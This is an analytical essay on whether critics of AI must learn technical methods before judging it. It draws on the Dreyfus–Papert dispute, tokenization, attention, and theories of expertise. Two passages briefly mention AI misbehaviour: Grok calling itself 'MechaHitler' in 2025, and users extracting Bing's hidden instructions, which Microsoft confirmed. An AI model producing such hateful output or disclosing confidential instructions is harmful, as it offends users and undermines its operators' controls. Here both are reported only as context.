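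Zitron complains of a double standard, under which critics have to be right about everything while companies can promise what they like. He adds in *If You Believe In Everything, You Believe In Nothing* that reporters worry too much about missing details that often don't affect the point. He has a case, since company leaders were too optimistic according to Todd's scorecard, and that doesn't seem to have hurt their credibility much. The remedy is to grade their promises as strictly as Zitron's predictions, including his prediction that OpenAI will collapse.

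### Refusing the terms of the debate

Bender (2026), in *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, rejects the label for a different reason. Rosenberg treats the dispute as one about whether AI is real and on its way, and she doesn't accept that this is the conversation people need to have. She and the sociologist Alex Hanna wrote *The AI Con* to redirect attention to the harms of making and using these systems. She also turns down a request from the business professor Ethan Mollick that critics test what the systems can do. Her position is strongest when set out as an argument about attention:

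1. AI systems cause harm now, through the data and labour that go into them and the ways employers and governments use them, and this doesn't depend on what later systems will do.
2. The public and lawmakers have limited attention, and the companies have far more money with which to direct it.
3. Debating how capable AI is, or when superintelligence will arrive, uses up that attention and makes the technology seem inevitable.
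4. So people who want to prevent the harms do better to refuse that debate and argue about labour law, data rights and the building of data centres.

People can object to AI without having a low opinion of what it can do. A union that objects to cameras in a warehouse, for example, doesn't need to know how accurate they are, and might object more if they were perfectly accurate.

Many mathematicians have reached a similar position knowing the results. After OpenAI's October release, the Association for Human Mathematics called it "a demonstration of power" and urged mathematicians to stop working with the company. Terence Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, shared the statement, according to TechRadar's *Has OpenAI started the 'mathpocalypse'?*. Tao can hardly be in denial about capability, since he predicted in Live Science's *AI is solving 'impossible' math problems*, from December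 2025, that AI would soon sweep through thousands of conjectures. Aaronson mocks the statement's line that mathematicians did not ask for this work by imagining G. H. Hardy saying the same to Ramanujan. But the signatories of a separate letter, including 28 Fields medalists, were concerned that solving problems in bulk would close off lines of inquiry without adding to anyone's understanding, whereas Ramanujan's identities opened up lines of inquiry and added to understanding.

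The third premise is the doubtful one. Disconnect's *Dismissing critics has “real and dangerous” consequences* supports it, arguing that Altman promoted the idea of superintelligence just as governments began to discuss regulation, and that accepting the idea leads to rules that suit the industry. More recently, claims about AI's power seem to have worked against the industry. Hindustan Times' *AI Solved One Math Problem and Everyone Freaked Out* reports that displays of mathematical ability, once a safe form of marketing, have started to backfire as Americans turn against AI. Fear of what AI can do may be part of why so many people want it to slow down.

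Refusing the debate also doesn't settle any capability claim. Whether Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, or whether agents can finish 41% of a set of freelance projects, doesn't depend on who profits from the discussion. Bender's own capability claims need the same evidence as anybody else's. She claims, for example, that language models produce text without reference to meaning, and the word "con" in her title suggests that the products don't do what their sellers say.

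Some of the aims she describes also depend on capability. A translators' union bargaining over a three-year contract has to decide whether to ask for limits on machine translation, higher rates for checking it or money for retraining. The best choice depends on how good machine translation will be in the third year, and if the union won't discuss that, its members will have to rely on the employer's estimate.

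## The dispute between Hubert Dreyfus and AI researchers

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus spent decades debating how capable AI is, a debate Bender would rather avoid. AI researchers often replied that he didn't know enough about computers to judge. Enough time has passed to check both sides' claims, so the dispute is a good test of the view that outsiders cannot judge AI.

### How RAND came to publish the attack

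In the early 1960s Dreyfus taught philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). Some of his students also studied under Marvin Minsky, who had founded the AI laboratory there. According to Science 85's *The Black Knight of A.I* (1985), they told Dreyfus that AI researchers were about to solve the problems of perception and understanding he was lecturing on. Dreyfus didn't believe them. He followed the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, who held that people make sense of the world through shared practices and skills, and Dreyfus doubted that anyone could write these down as rules. He had a stake in the answer, because if the AI researchers were right, his school of philosophy was wrong.

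The RAND Corporation, a research organisation in California, hired the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus to evaluate the AI research of Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two of the field's founders. As Brey (2001) recounts in *Hubert Dreyfus*, RAND recruited him through his brother Stuart, who worked there as a computer specialist. Paul Armer, who hired Dreyfus, expected an impartial review and did not know that Dreyfus had already published an objection to one of Simon's talks. Dreyfus's paper compared AI to alchemy. Newell and Simon protested, and Armer delayed publication, but he decided that disliking the paper's conclusion was no reason to suppress it. RAND released it in December 1965, and it sold very well. Simon called it "garbage" and resented seeing RAND's name on it.

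### What Dreyfus argued

In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) began by comparing AI researchers' predictions with their results. In 1957 Simon had predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion and would discover and prove an important new theorem. By 1965 the chess program that Newell and Simon had written with their colleague J. C. Shaw had lost to a ten-year-old novice in 35 moves. Five US government agencies had spent about $16 million on machine translation, and leading researchers no longer expected fully automatic translation of high quality. In game playing, translation and problem solving, Dreyfus saw quick success on simple cases lead to large promises, followed by slower progress. Programs that recognise patterns, such as printed letters, had no easy early successes, but they also fell short of researchers' predictions.

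Dreyfus's explanation was that people rely on tacit skill, which they can't fully put into words. The chess programs of the time searched through possible moves, whereas a human player first notices that a rook is undefended, or that one side of the board looks weak, and only then works through the moves. He thought that cues from all over the board guide the player's attention without the player considering them one at a time, and he called this fringe consciousness.

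People can also tell what is essential to a problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon's program planned logical proofs by leaving out the minor steps, but they had sorted the 12 permitted operations into eight essential and four inessential ones themselves. Dreyfus thought the programmers had supplied the insight before the program started.

Finally, people tolerate ambiguity and interpret words only as precisely as the situation requires. "Stand near me" can mean a few inches to a child in a crowd and a mile to a fellow scientist at Los Alamos. Dreyfus borrowed another example from Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, a leading researcher in machine translation. In a story about a boy looking for his toy box, readers come to the sentence "The box was in the pen." They know that a toy box won't fit inside a writing pen, so they think of a playpen. Bar-Hillel believed that no imaginable program could work this out,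 because people know far too many facts of this kind to list.

Dreyfus's general argument runs roughly like this:

1. A digital computer can use only discrete, fully explicit information, which it processes by strict rules.
2. In everyday situations people draw on an open-ended range of facts, needs and context that they never make fully explicit.
3. A program that tried to make all of this explicit would never finish. It would need an endless list of facts, or further rules for choosing the relevant ones, or the meaning of every word in a passage before it could settle the meaning of any.
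4. So digital computers cannot match people in everyday situations.

Dreyfus left open the possibility that a machine could be intelligent. He expected digital computers to do well at tasks with simple, exact rules, and thought a different kind of machine, more like a brain, might do the rest. He accepted that a digital computer could in principle simulate the physics of the brain, but nobody knew the equations, and he thought solving them would take far too long.

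### Papert's "Budget of Fallacies"

Seymour Papert, a mathematician who worked with Minsky at MIT, replied to Dreyfus in January 1968 with *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, which mixes corrections that anyone can check with remarks about Dreyfus himself.

Dreyfus wrote that a checkers program can explore all possibilities to a depth of as many as twenty moves, and he used this to explain why programs played checkers better than chess. Simple arithmetic is enough to correct him. With just five legal moves a turn, there are 5^20, or about 95 trillion, sequences of twenty moves. A computer that examined one every microsecond would need three years to choose a single move. Dreyfus also drew general conclusions from the time a computer takes to search a long list item by item. Papert pointed out that a program doesn't have to search that way, just as nobody reads the whole telephone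 directory to find one name.

Papert responded to the supposed circle in language with two equations, x + y = 101 and x − y = 99. Each unknown depends on the other, yet the equations have a solution, x = 100 and y = 1. This shows that mutual dependence doesn't make a problem unsolvable, though it doesn't show how to turn an English sentence into equations. Papert agreed that ambiguity was a serious practical problem, but he complained that Dreyfus treated his own failure to think of a method as evidence that none existed.

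He also found a double standard in Dreyfus's argument that a program betting on horses must ignore some facts, such as a horse's allergy to goldenrod, and would therefore sometimes do worse than an intelligent person. Human gamblers ignore facts too. Dreyfus had also drawn conclusions about every possible digital computer from the small machines of the first decade, without considering what a machine with a million times their capacity might do.

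The correction that matters most today is to the first premise, that digital machines can use only explicit information. If a computer stores only the average brightness of a region in a picture, that number depends on every point in the region, but the computer has no explicit value for any of them. Papert concluded that Dreyfus had no clear sense of "explicit" that made the premise true.

Some of Papert's corrections concern how fairly Dreyfus represented other people. Dreyfus had quoted the mathematician Norbert Wiener as saying that chess machines could follow the textbooks into the middle game, but left out the next sentence, in which Wiener said that the machines would "commit absurdities" when they went wrong. Dreyfus had also accused Simon of using a 1962 article to suggest that the chess prediction was nearly fulfilled. Papert replied that the article tested rules for people to follow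 in finding checkmates, and that four months later Newell's group openly called its chess programs mediocre.

Papert's other remarks are about Dreyfus as a person. He wrote that Dreyfus "knows nothing about the technical issues" and that a taxi driver or Papert's Aunt Agatha would reach the same conclusions. He called it cowardly to fill humanities departments with phenomenologists (philosophers who start from lived experience) to assure everyone that computers would stay out of "uniquely human" activities.

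The technical errors justify a low opinion of Dreyfus's knowledge of programming and are a reason to check what he says about it, but they aren't evidence about his motives. Dreyfus had been impolite too, writing of "intellectual smog" and optimism that "borders on self-delusion". But the hostility went beyond insults. Joseph Weizenbaum, the creator of ELIZA, disagreed with Dreyfus but made a point of eating lunch with him because Weizenbaum's colleagues in AI would not. Philip Agre, who trained in AI at MIT, later described how hard AI researchers found it to hear critics who didn't use their technical language.

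### The chess game

In 1967 Papert arranged for Dreyfus to play chess against Mac Hack, a program by Richard Greenblatt of MIT. Dreyfus lost badly. A newsletter for AI researchers printed the game beside his 1965 statement that "no chess program can play even amateur chess". Dreyfus protested that he had been describing the programs of the day and had made no prediction.

He was right about that sentence. Dreyfus had also called the limits of chess programs "only a practical objection", because a computer could in principle work through every possible game. But he did make predictions elsewhere in the same paper. He listed chess among the activities in which digital computers could make only slight progress, and said that significant developments in those activities would have to wait for an entirely different kind of machine. He also said there would always be games that people can win and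 machines cannot.

Papert argued that Dreyfus faced a dilemma. If Dreyfus dismissed Mac Hack as insignificant because it couldn't beat the world chess champion, he was only denying that computers would surpass the best people, and researchers who hoped for ordinary human ability were not deluded. If he accepted that Mac Hack was significant, the method that had led him to expect otherwise was unreliable.

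The 1967 game showed that a digital computer could beat an amateur, less than two years after Dreyfus had written that none could play at that level. It was therefore evidence against his claim that the limit was near. But one game against an amateur shows little about how strong the program was, and nothing about whether it chose moves as people do or whether computers could handle translation or common sense. Simon had expected a computer to be world champion by 1967, and Deep Blue didn't beat Kasparov until 30 years later. But Deep Blue was a digital computer, and it won mostly by searching through moves.

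### McCarthy's reply and the case for neural networks

Science 85 reports that by 1985 many AI researchers had moderated their position, after programs that worked in tiny artificial worlds failed to extend to the real one. The best-known example, SHRDLU, could discuss a set of toy blocks intelligently but was hopeless at anything else. Robert Wilensky, who ran the AI laboratory at Berkeley, agreed that some things are harder to capture in formal rules than others, but asked, "why say at this stage that it's going to fail?"

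John McCarthy, who had helped to name the field, made the same objection more fully in two short replies to the Dreyfus brothers. In *Reply to Dreyfus's*, McCarthy (1986) accepted that nobody had solved the problem of giving machines common sense, but argued that this didn't prove it unsolvable. Researchers had posed the problem in the 1950s, but they didn't begin to formalise reasoning in which a new fact can overturn an earlier conclusion until the late 1970s. McCarthy had expected the problem to be hard when he proposed working on it in 1958, so not everyone shared Simon's optimism. He also pointed out that people observe very little of what their brains do, so a person may go through several steps to recognise a face without noticing them.

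The brothers had meanwhile proposed a mechanism of their own. They argued that beginners follow rules, but experts have met so many cases that they respond directly to a situation. McCarthy welcomed them as participants in AI theory, but objected that their theory seemed to reduce skill to learned responses and leave out the mind's internal state. He asked how it would explain Sherlock Holmes, who combined the facts that a dog didn't bark and that the horse trainer was its master to infer that the trainer had stolen the horse. McCarthy admitted that he hadn't had time to read the book in which the brothers set out their mechanism.

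Neural networks have since partly supported both sides. They learn from examples, as the Dreyfus brothers thought experts do, and they can combine facts from different sources without McCarthy's logic. But they have a rich internal state, which McCarthy thought any working mechanism would need. The network trained on Othello moves, for example, represented the board internally.

*Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), by Hubert Dreyfus and his brother Stuart, describes two rival AI programmes from the 1950s. Newell and Simon treated intelligence as the manipulation of symbols by formal rules, and held that every intelligent system must work this way. Frank Rosenblatt built perceptrons, simple neural networks that learned to sort patterns. Both programmes had early successes, and all three men made exaggerated claims. In 1959, for instance, Rosenblatt announced a machine "capable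 of having original ideas".

By 1970 only a few poorly funded groups were still working on neural networks. The immediate cause was a book by Minsky and Papert, who were competing with the perceptron projects for money. They proved that a network with a single layer can't practically compute certain functions, such as whether the number of active inputs is odd or even. The smallest case is a unit that must switch on when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. The proofs were correct but didn't cover networks with more layers. For those, Minsky and Papert offered only an "intuitive judgment that the extension is sterile", which they invited others to explain or reject.

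Dreyfus and Dreyfus blame the turn away from perceptrons largely on a philosophical tradition, running from Plato through Descartes, that equates understanding with having a theory built from separate elements. They also point out that symbolic programs were already proving theorems, while perceptrons needed a great deal of calculation just to tell horizontal lines from vertical ones. Given the computers of the time, this seems enough to explain why researchers preferred symbols, though it didn't justify abandoning perceptrons so completely.

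Dreyfus never fully trusted neural networks. In *What Computers Still Can't Do*, the 1992 edition of his main book on AI, he doubted that a network would generalise as people do unless it had needs and a body like theirs.

### Collins's review

Harry Collins, who studied the experimenter's regress and later worked on a theory of expertise, reviewed that edition in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 1996. He accepted much of the case against symbolic AI but thought Dreyfus gave too much weight to the individual's body. Dreyfus held that understanding what a chair is depends on having a body that bends and gets tired, while Collins thought it depends mainly on belonging to a society that uses chairs and talks about them. He cited Madeleine, a patient of the neurologist Oliver Sacks, who was blind from birth and had never used her hands. She spoke fluently and intelligently about a world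 she knew largely from conversation and books that others had read to her.

Collins also objected to Dreyfus's division of knowledge, which treated mathematics and similar subjects as naturally suited to machines. Collins thought machines succeed where people have chosen to act in a uniform, machine-like way, and that even arithmetic depends on social conventions about when and how to use it.

A language model is a much more extreme case than Madeleine, because it has no body and has learned about chairs mostly from text and pictures. Its fluency counts against the view that talking sensibly about chairs requires a body that can sit. Collins and Dreyfus could both still deny that it understands chairs, which is a separate question.

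### Claim by claim

| Claim in the 1965 paper | How it has turned out |
|---|---|
| AI is far behind Simon's ten-year predictions | Right |
| A dictionary and grammar rules are not enough for good translation | Right |
| Hand-written rules won't give machines everyday common sense | Right so far, though nobody has proved it impossible |
| Digital computers can make only slight progress at chess | Wrong |
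| Using natural language and recognising distorted patterns require a machine that isn't digital | Wrong |
| People don't think by unconsciously searching through lists | Plausible, but his evidence was mostly how thinking feels and what people say while solving problems |

The two wrong claims about digital computers cover much of what Dreyfus thought machines could not do. In *Alchemy and AI*, a set of computer science slides, Wollowski (2024) revisits the four areas in which Dreyfus saw stagnation and judges that neural networks now outperform people in all of them except problem solving. AI has since solved many open problems in mathematics, so that exception is now much smaller.

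Neural networks show where the general argument fails. Its first premise, that a digital computer follows strict rules, could mean that the machine does exact arithmetic according to a program. This is true of a computer running a language model, but it doesn't limit what the model can learn about boxes and pens. The argument needs the premise to mean that somebody must give the machine explicit rules about boxes and pens, which is false. Developers never write such rules. Training adjusts billions of weights, and the model then treats "pen" differently depending on the surrounding words. Papert's example of average brightness had already shown that a digital machine can use information it doesn't store explicitly.

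Dreyfus came close to describing the solution when he quoted Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory. Shannon had imagined a computer that works with patterns and "vague similarities", and whose individual components have no simple, easily described function. A neural network fits this description well and can run on a digital computer, though Dreyfus thought Shannon's description required a different kind of machine.

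### Who was vindicated

Dreyfus's defenders say AI made its great advances on everyday tasks only after researchers stopped trying to write down the rules, an approach he had told them would fail. Daniel Crevier, an AI researcher and historian, thinks time has confirmed some of Dreyfus's comments. Brey adds that several influential researchers used Dreyfus's ideas in their own work. In 2007 Dreyfus said he figured he had won because the other side had given up.

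Papert's defenders can answer that digital computers now do what Dreyfus said they couldn't, and that much of this became possible through a huge increase in capacity, which Papert had accused him of ignoring. In 1985 Dreyfus told Science 85 that in 20 years people would probably have stopped trying and their approach would look as misguided as alchemy. By 2005 hand-written rules were no longer central to AI, but research continued and soon produced far more capable systems.

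Dreyfus correctly identified the weakness of symbolic AI but mistook it for a limit on digital computers. Papert saw that this inference was invalid, but he expected progress to come from programs with more structured knowledge, and he helped turn the field away from neural networks. Rosenblatt has a better claim than either to have backed the right method, though he greatly overstated what his machines could do.

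The case gives only mixed support to the view that outsiders can't judge. Dreyfus's lack of training probably explains his mistakes about checkers and list searching, which a programmer could have corrected quickly. It doesn't explain his confidence that AI was near its limit, since Bar-Hillel, an expert on translation, was just as sure that no program could interpret the sentence about the pen. Simon was also an expert, and he predicted a computer chess champion 30 years too early. Dreyfus was most reliable on matters he could check without writing a program, such as what researchers had promised, by what date, and what they had reported in their papers. He also had help from insiders, since his brother was a computer specialist and much of his evidence came from researchers like Bar-Hillel.

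In June 2026, Stager and Martinez reported in *Why is a 60-year-old AI argument going viral?* that Dreyfus's paper was spreading on social media as a skeptical text about AI. The two educators, who had worked with Papert, offered his memo in reply and said that the errors he identified are just as common in today's debates. They thought readers could learn from both texts. They summarize Dreyfus as arguing that no computer, however powerful, could ever replicate human intelligence, but he said this only of digital computers. He named the human brain as the one existing prototype of a machine that could do what digital computers could not. People who share his paper as an argument against current AI face a bigger problem, because current systems are digital and already do several of the things he thought would require a nondigital machine.

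## Whether critics must first learn the technical methods

Papert thought that Dreyfus didn't know enough about computers to judge them, and people now say the same about many critics of AI. They seldom spell out the argument, which could run like this:

1. Some claims about AI depend on technical facts, such as how developers train a model.
2. People who don't know these facts make predictable mistakes about such claims.
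3. Anyone who writes or advises on AI for a living can learn the facts at a reasonable cost.
4. So these people should learn the facts before they judge.

The first premise is true, but it covers only some claims. Ben can find out whether his hospital's waiting list has moved without knowing how the AI was trained. A columnist makes a technical claim if she writes that chatbots only repeat their training data, but not if she writes that a chatbot gave her mother dangerous advice. The norm is easier to defend if it requires people to learn only the facts their own claims depend on.

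Dreyfus's error about checkers supports the second premise, and so does a more recent slip by the sociologist Harry Collins. Collins (2024) writes in *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge* that neural networks make random guesses, which some form of supervision then confirms or rejects. That is a little like reinforcement learning, but in most training a computer calculates whether raising or lowering each weight would reduce the error, then adjusts all the weights slightly. Random guessing would be far too slow with billions of weights, so a reader who took Collins literally would badly underestimate how well networks can learn.

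The slip hardly affects Collins's conclusion, though. He argues that language models make things up as fluently as they report facts because they never had the early upbringing in which people learn what lying is. He may be wrong, but a better description of how training adjusts weights wouldn't show it. Someone who finds a technical error in a critic's work still has to show that the conclusion depends on it.

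Little systematic evidence supports the second premise. Ballantyne and Dunning, in *Trespassing Onto Other Experts' Turf*, report that people who lacked basic knowledge of the scientific method were much more dismissive of scientists than people who had it. That finding is about science in general, and trusting scientists more isn't the same as judging a particular claim correctly.

The third premise depends on how much a critic has to learn. Even if that is only a little, the conclusion doesn't quite follow, because a critic could ask an expert, as a judge hears a chemist's testimony without studying chemistry. The argument also applies to enthusiasts. An investor who praises a model without knowing what a token is has the same gap in knowledge as a skeptic who dismisses the model without knowing, but people complain less about the investor's.

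### What different levels of knowledge are good for

| Level | A question it helps to answer | A question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Knowing the stages of training | Did yesterday's conversation change the model's weights? | Why did the model fail at this task? |
| Explaining tokens and attention | Why does a very long document cost so much to process? | Can the model write a good legal brief? |
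| Reading papers critically | Does this experiment support its headline? | Will this method still work in a much larger model? |
| Doing research | Is this surprising result probably a bug? | What will AI do to wages? |

The first level takes an afternoon to learn and is enough to prevent some mistakes. *What Good Does Knowledge of LLMs Do?*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives the example of Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, which began calling itself MechaHitler in July 2025. People who think that programmers write a chatbot's answers will assume that somebody ordered this. Knowing that training sets the weights lets people see that xAI could have been trying to change something else and caused this by accident, though they still need evidence about what xAI did.

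The levels don't have a strict order. A mathematician who had never heard of the attention mechanism could have found that some of the River Crossing puzzles in Apple's study were impossible, while an engineer who trains models every day may have little practice in judging a randomised trial like METR's. Reading papers critically takes statistics and skepticism at least as much as knowledge of neural networks.

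### Counting letters and reading long texts

In 2024 many people posted screenshots of chatbots saying that "strawberry" contains two r's. The technical explanation is tokenization. Before a model processes a text, a program cuts it into tokens and replaces each with a number. One scheme cuts "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry", so the model receives three numbers, none of which shows that "berry" has two r's. To count the r's correctly, the model must have learned how each token is spelled and must add up the r's in all three.

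Asking a model how many times a letter appears in a word tests spelling as well as counting, and the model sees the spelling only indirectly, through tokens. Putting spaces between the letters gives most of them their own token, which makes the task much easier. Failing the task is therefore poor evidence about tasks in which the tokens contain the information the model needs. Someone who doesn't know this may conclude from the failure that the model can't do arithmetic or find a fault in a program.

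Tokenization made the chatbots likely to miscount the letters, but some defenders went too far in saying it made the task impossible. The same chatbots could usually spell the word when asked, so they had the information. Later reasoning models still read tokens, but they often wrote the letters out first and counted correctly. The earlier chatbots also answered without working anything out, and users had good reason to complain about how sure the chatbots sounded.

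The second example needs some mathematics. Language models combine information from different parts of a text through attention, and the standard formula is

softmax(QKᵀ/√d)V

For each token, the model computes three lists of numbers, or vectors, called a query, a key and a value. Q, K and V are tables of these vectors, with one row per token. QKᵀ compares every query with every key and gives each pair a similarity score. Dividing by √d, where d is the length of a query or key, keeps the scores from growing too large. Softmax turns the scores for each token into positive weights that add up to 1. For example, scores of 2, 1 and 0 become about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying these weights by V gives each token a weighted average of the values.

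A text of n tokens needs n² comparisons between tokens, so 1,000 tokens need a million and 10,000 need 100 million. Making the context (the text a model takes into account at once) ten times longer therefore takes a hundred times as many comparisons. Chatbots compare each token only with itself and earlier ones, which roughly halves both numbers but barely changes the ratio.

If Anyone Builds It infers that a project ten times larger needs a hundred times the computing power unless developers do something clever. That holds for attention's comparisons between tokens but not for the total work, because most of the other work grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. For a model with GPT-3's dimensions and standard attention, going from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens multiplies the total work by about 11, and going from 100,000 to a million multiplies it by about 62. People who can explain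 attention can evidently still draw too strong a conclusion from it. Concluding that AI can never handle large software projects would be a worse mistake, since an agent can search for the files it needs and keep notes on the rest.

### The transformer quiz

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Soares, tells a story about the learn-first norm on the book's website. At a conference in Washington for people working on AI policy, two strangers asked him how transformers work. Nearly all large language models use the transformer, an attention-based design that Google researchers published in 2017. Yudkowsky said it would be easier with a whiteboard and began explaining queries, keys and values in terms he hoped a beginner could follow. The strangers eventually explained that they were AI programmers who had been asking the same question of everyone who claimed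 to work in AI policy, and that he was the first who could answer it.

Yudkowsky was "a bit worried" by this. The story is some evidence that many people in AI policy lacked the second level of knowledge, although he doesn't say how many people the programmers had asked. It doesn't show that those who lacked it gave worse advice. A lawyer who drafts liability rules for AI accidents, for example, may never need to know what a query is.

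He thinks people in AI policy probably don't need to know how to sketch the query, key and value matrices, though in a group of dozens he would feel better if at least one person could. He considers other facts more useful, such as how few people invented the transformer and how much better it was than earlier designs, because the same could happen again. Someone drafting a treaty should know that training a model and running it are separate stages today, and that a new method might change this.

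Yudkowsky admits that he can't reproduce one common component, SwiGLU, from memory. He looked up the details and found nothing that mattered to larger questions. He did think it was worth knowing that the paper introducing SwiGLU offers no explanation of why such components work and attributes their success "to divine benevolence".

He also disputes the claim that only researchers at the cutting edge can judge whether AI is dangerous. He argues that experts who know something decisive can usually point to the formula or experiment that outsiders have missed, and he can't recall a case where experts claimed knowledge that no technically literate outsider could grasp and turned out to be right. Collins's early research partly contradicts this. In the 1970s, Collins found that laboratories could not build a new kind of laser from published instructions alone and needed contact with people who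 had already built one. Some expert knowledge is hard to put into words. But anyone could see whether a finished laser worked, so outsiders did not have to trust the builders blindly.

### What it costs to learn

Cosma Shalizi, a statistician, had trouble understanding transformers even though he had been programming neural networks since the early 1990s. In *"Attention", "Transformers", in Neural Network "Large Language Models"* (2023), he describes reading the 2017 paper on transformers carefully several times. He could follow the mathematics but couldn't grasp what attention was supposed to do, and several tutorials didn't help. After reading a set of lecture notes from Stanford, he recognised attention as kernel smoothing, a method that two statisticians published independently in 1964. It estimates an unknown value by averaging known ones, giving more weight to those whose inputs are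 more similar to its own.

Shalizi is an expert in a neighbouring field and still found the literature opaque, so learning it may be harder for a philosopher or a journalist than people in AI assume. Better explanations help, and Shalizi now recommends several, including a complete miniature language model that Karpathy wrote in 200 lines of code. Shalizi's case also shows that latecomers can contribute, since statisticians know a lot about kernel smoothing that people in AI could use. By 2019, others had published the connection between kernel smoothing and attention, and had used ideas from the older field to improve the attention mechanisms of the time.

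Shalizi is careful not to use his discovery to belittle the models. He pairs "it's just kernel smoothing" with "you can do that with just kernel smoothing!?!" and points out that nobody had achieved anything comparable with such methods before.

But he understood the mechanism and still drew a bad inference. He was convinced that people who thought they had extracted a chatbot's hidden instructions were fooling themselves, partly because he believed the model had no way to distinguish its instructions from the rest of its input. After readers objected, he conceded that he might have underestimated attention. He still insisted, correctly, that models easily invent instructions, and he asked for a case that the developers had confirmed. Microsoft had come close to confirming one in February 2023, when it told The Verge that rules users had extracted from its Bing chatbot were part of an evolving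 list of controls. Finding that case required following the news, and knowing the mathematics would not have helped.

Learning the technical methods had a different drawback for Philip Agre, who earned a doctorate at MIT's AI laboratory in 1988 and later became a social scientist. Agre (1997) recalls that his training had taught him to read everything as a description of a mechanism, and that he "literally could not read" nontechnical fields beyond a popular level. He filled notebooks with accounts of washing dishes and taking out the trash, because the field's idea that people act by making and carrying out plans didn't match how he got through a day. He could say what he thought was wrong only after years of struggling with philosophy and sociology.

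By then Agre's colleagues couldn't understand him. They told him that if his alternative was so good, he should use it to write programs that solved problems better than theirs. Agre came to think that this demand shuts out most criticism, because it forces critics to state their disagreement in the terms they reject. He and his fellow student David Chapman did build programs, including Pengi, which played a video game by improvising instead of planning. Other researchers cited it widely, but Agre later concluded that it had repeated some of the confusions it was meant to avoid.

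It is fair to demand a better program only from a critic who claims to have a better method. A critic can show that the present method fails without offering a replacement, just as a doctor can show that a drug doesn't work without inventing another. Agre's memoir concerns one small field in the 1980s, and his experience may not be typical. Still, it casts doubt on the learn-first argument's unstated assumption that technical training removes errors without adding any.

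Agre proposed a "critical technical practice", which combines building systems with questioning the field's ideas. A critic who thinks a project rests on a false idea about people should first work out what practical difficulty the idea ought to cause, and then see whether the builders run into it. If they don't, the critic has to ask why. This makes a philosophical objection testable, and working out the expected difficulty usually takes some technical knowledge.

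### Who counts as an expert

Collins and his fellow sociologist Robert Evans developed a theory of expertise that gives the norm a stronger basis. Their 2002 paper *Third Wave of Science Studies* distinguished contributory expertise, the ability to do the work of a field, from interactional expertise, the ability to discuss the field competently with its practitioners without doing the work.

Collins acquired interactional expertise himself by spending years among physicists who were looking for gravitational waves. Collins and Evans (2015), in *Expertise Revisited I*, quote from a heated argument he had in 2000 with Barry Barish, the director of LIGO, a project to detect the waves with instruments four kilometres long. Collins, drawing on the views of a disaffected LIGO scientist, said that the team should first do more research on noise in its 40-metre prototype. Barish replied that the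 prototype was already close to the sensitivity they needed, and that the rest was engineering. Collins had enough expertise to argue the point, but Barish seems to have been right, since the large instruments later reached the planned sensitivity.

Collins and Evans go further and suggest that a person with only interactional expertise could, in principle, do as well as a practitioner in any test that uses language alone. They call this a bold conjecture that may be wrong. In 2007 they ran tests with blind people to find where the conjecture would fail, and were surprised that the results supported it.

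If Collins and Evans are right, a critic needn't have trained a model but does need more than a textbook, because interactional expertise comes from long immersion in practitioners' talk. *Evans and Collins (2007) Expertises* (2009), a set of notes on their book, lists lesser kinds of knowledge. Popular understanding is adequate only for settled science, and current AI isn't settled. Someone who has only read a field's papers may not know which of them its researchers consider important. A journalist who has talked with AI researchers every week for years could therefore be better placed to criticize the work than an academic who has only read their papers. Collins and Evans also warn against people who claim interactional expertise without showing how they got it.

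Formal qualifications matter little in this theory. After the Chernobyl disaster, radioactive rain fell on hill farms in Cumbria, in the north of England. Collins and Evans credit the sheep farmers there with contributory expertise, because they knew how their animals and the rainwater behaved on the hills, and in some respects knew more than the government's scientists. The scientists were reluctant to listen. Collins and Evans think it would have been enough for the scientists to learn to understand the farmers. By the same reasoning, a translator who has corrected machine translations for ten years has expertise in how useful they are, and AI researchers who want to know this should learn from her.

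AIDS activists in San Francisco gained a say in how researchers ran clinical trials only after they had learned the language of the science. This is a good practical reason for critics to learn the technical terms, but it doesn't show that the activists were wrong before they learned them.

Collins and Evans also hold that scientists have no special authority outside their own specialty. Eryk Salvaggio, who writes and lectures on AI, makes a similar point about computer scientists in Cybernetic Forests' *The Computer Science Fetish*. Someone who works on compilers, the programs that translate code for a machine, can make overconfident claims about language models, and people can't tell from the title "computer scientist" that the subject is outside that person's specialty.

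Salvaggio learned this from an embarrassing exchange. After he gave a talk at Berkeley, a person who claimed to work at its AI laboratory accused him online of using outdated language. Salvaggio panicked and began checking his understanding. He wrote that language models can't express intent, and the person answered that one "simply takes the intentional stance" toward them. The intentional stance is the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a thing's behaviour by treating it as a rational agent, so the answer was an interpretation that didn't draw on technical knowledge. Salvaggio then looked at the person's profile, which gave the pronouns "AGI/ASI". When he asked who the person meant by "we" and "our", the person replied that an "aspiring post-human entity" used the plural to accommodate its AI agents.

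Salvaggio blames himself for deferring to a title, and says that most of the laboratory's 300 or so affiliates are nothing like his critic. But the critic also made a claim that deserved an answer. Salvaggio had said that these systems follow instructions and not the intent behind them, and the critic replied that anyone who had tried Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, would know this was false. A test could measure how often an agent does what a user meant when that differs from the literal instruction, and the critic's odd views about being post-human have no bearing on the result.

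### Choosing between experts

Most people will never reach even interactional expertise in AI, and they still have to decide whom to believe. The philosopher Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asks how a novice can reasonably choose between two experts who contradict each other. He lists five kinds of evidence:

- the arguments that the two experts give
- how many other experts agree with each of them
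- what people who can judge their competence think of them, including the degrees they hold
- their interests and biases
- their track records

The arguments are the hardest for a novice to use. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if it belongs to the field and the novice can't check it, and exoteric if it lies outside the field and the novice may be able to check it. In the dispute over Apple's puzzles, Chan's explanation of why Claude's working got shorter is esoteric for most readers. But anyone with some patience can check whether a three-person boat can carry six pairs across a river.

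Novices can also watch how the experts argue. If one expert answers every objection and the other never does, that suggests the first knows more, although Goldman warns that a practised debater can give the same impression. Written exchanges seem a better guide than podcasts because they leave time to look things up.

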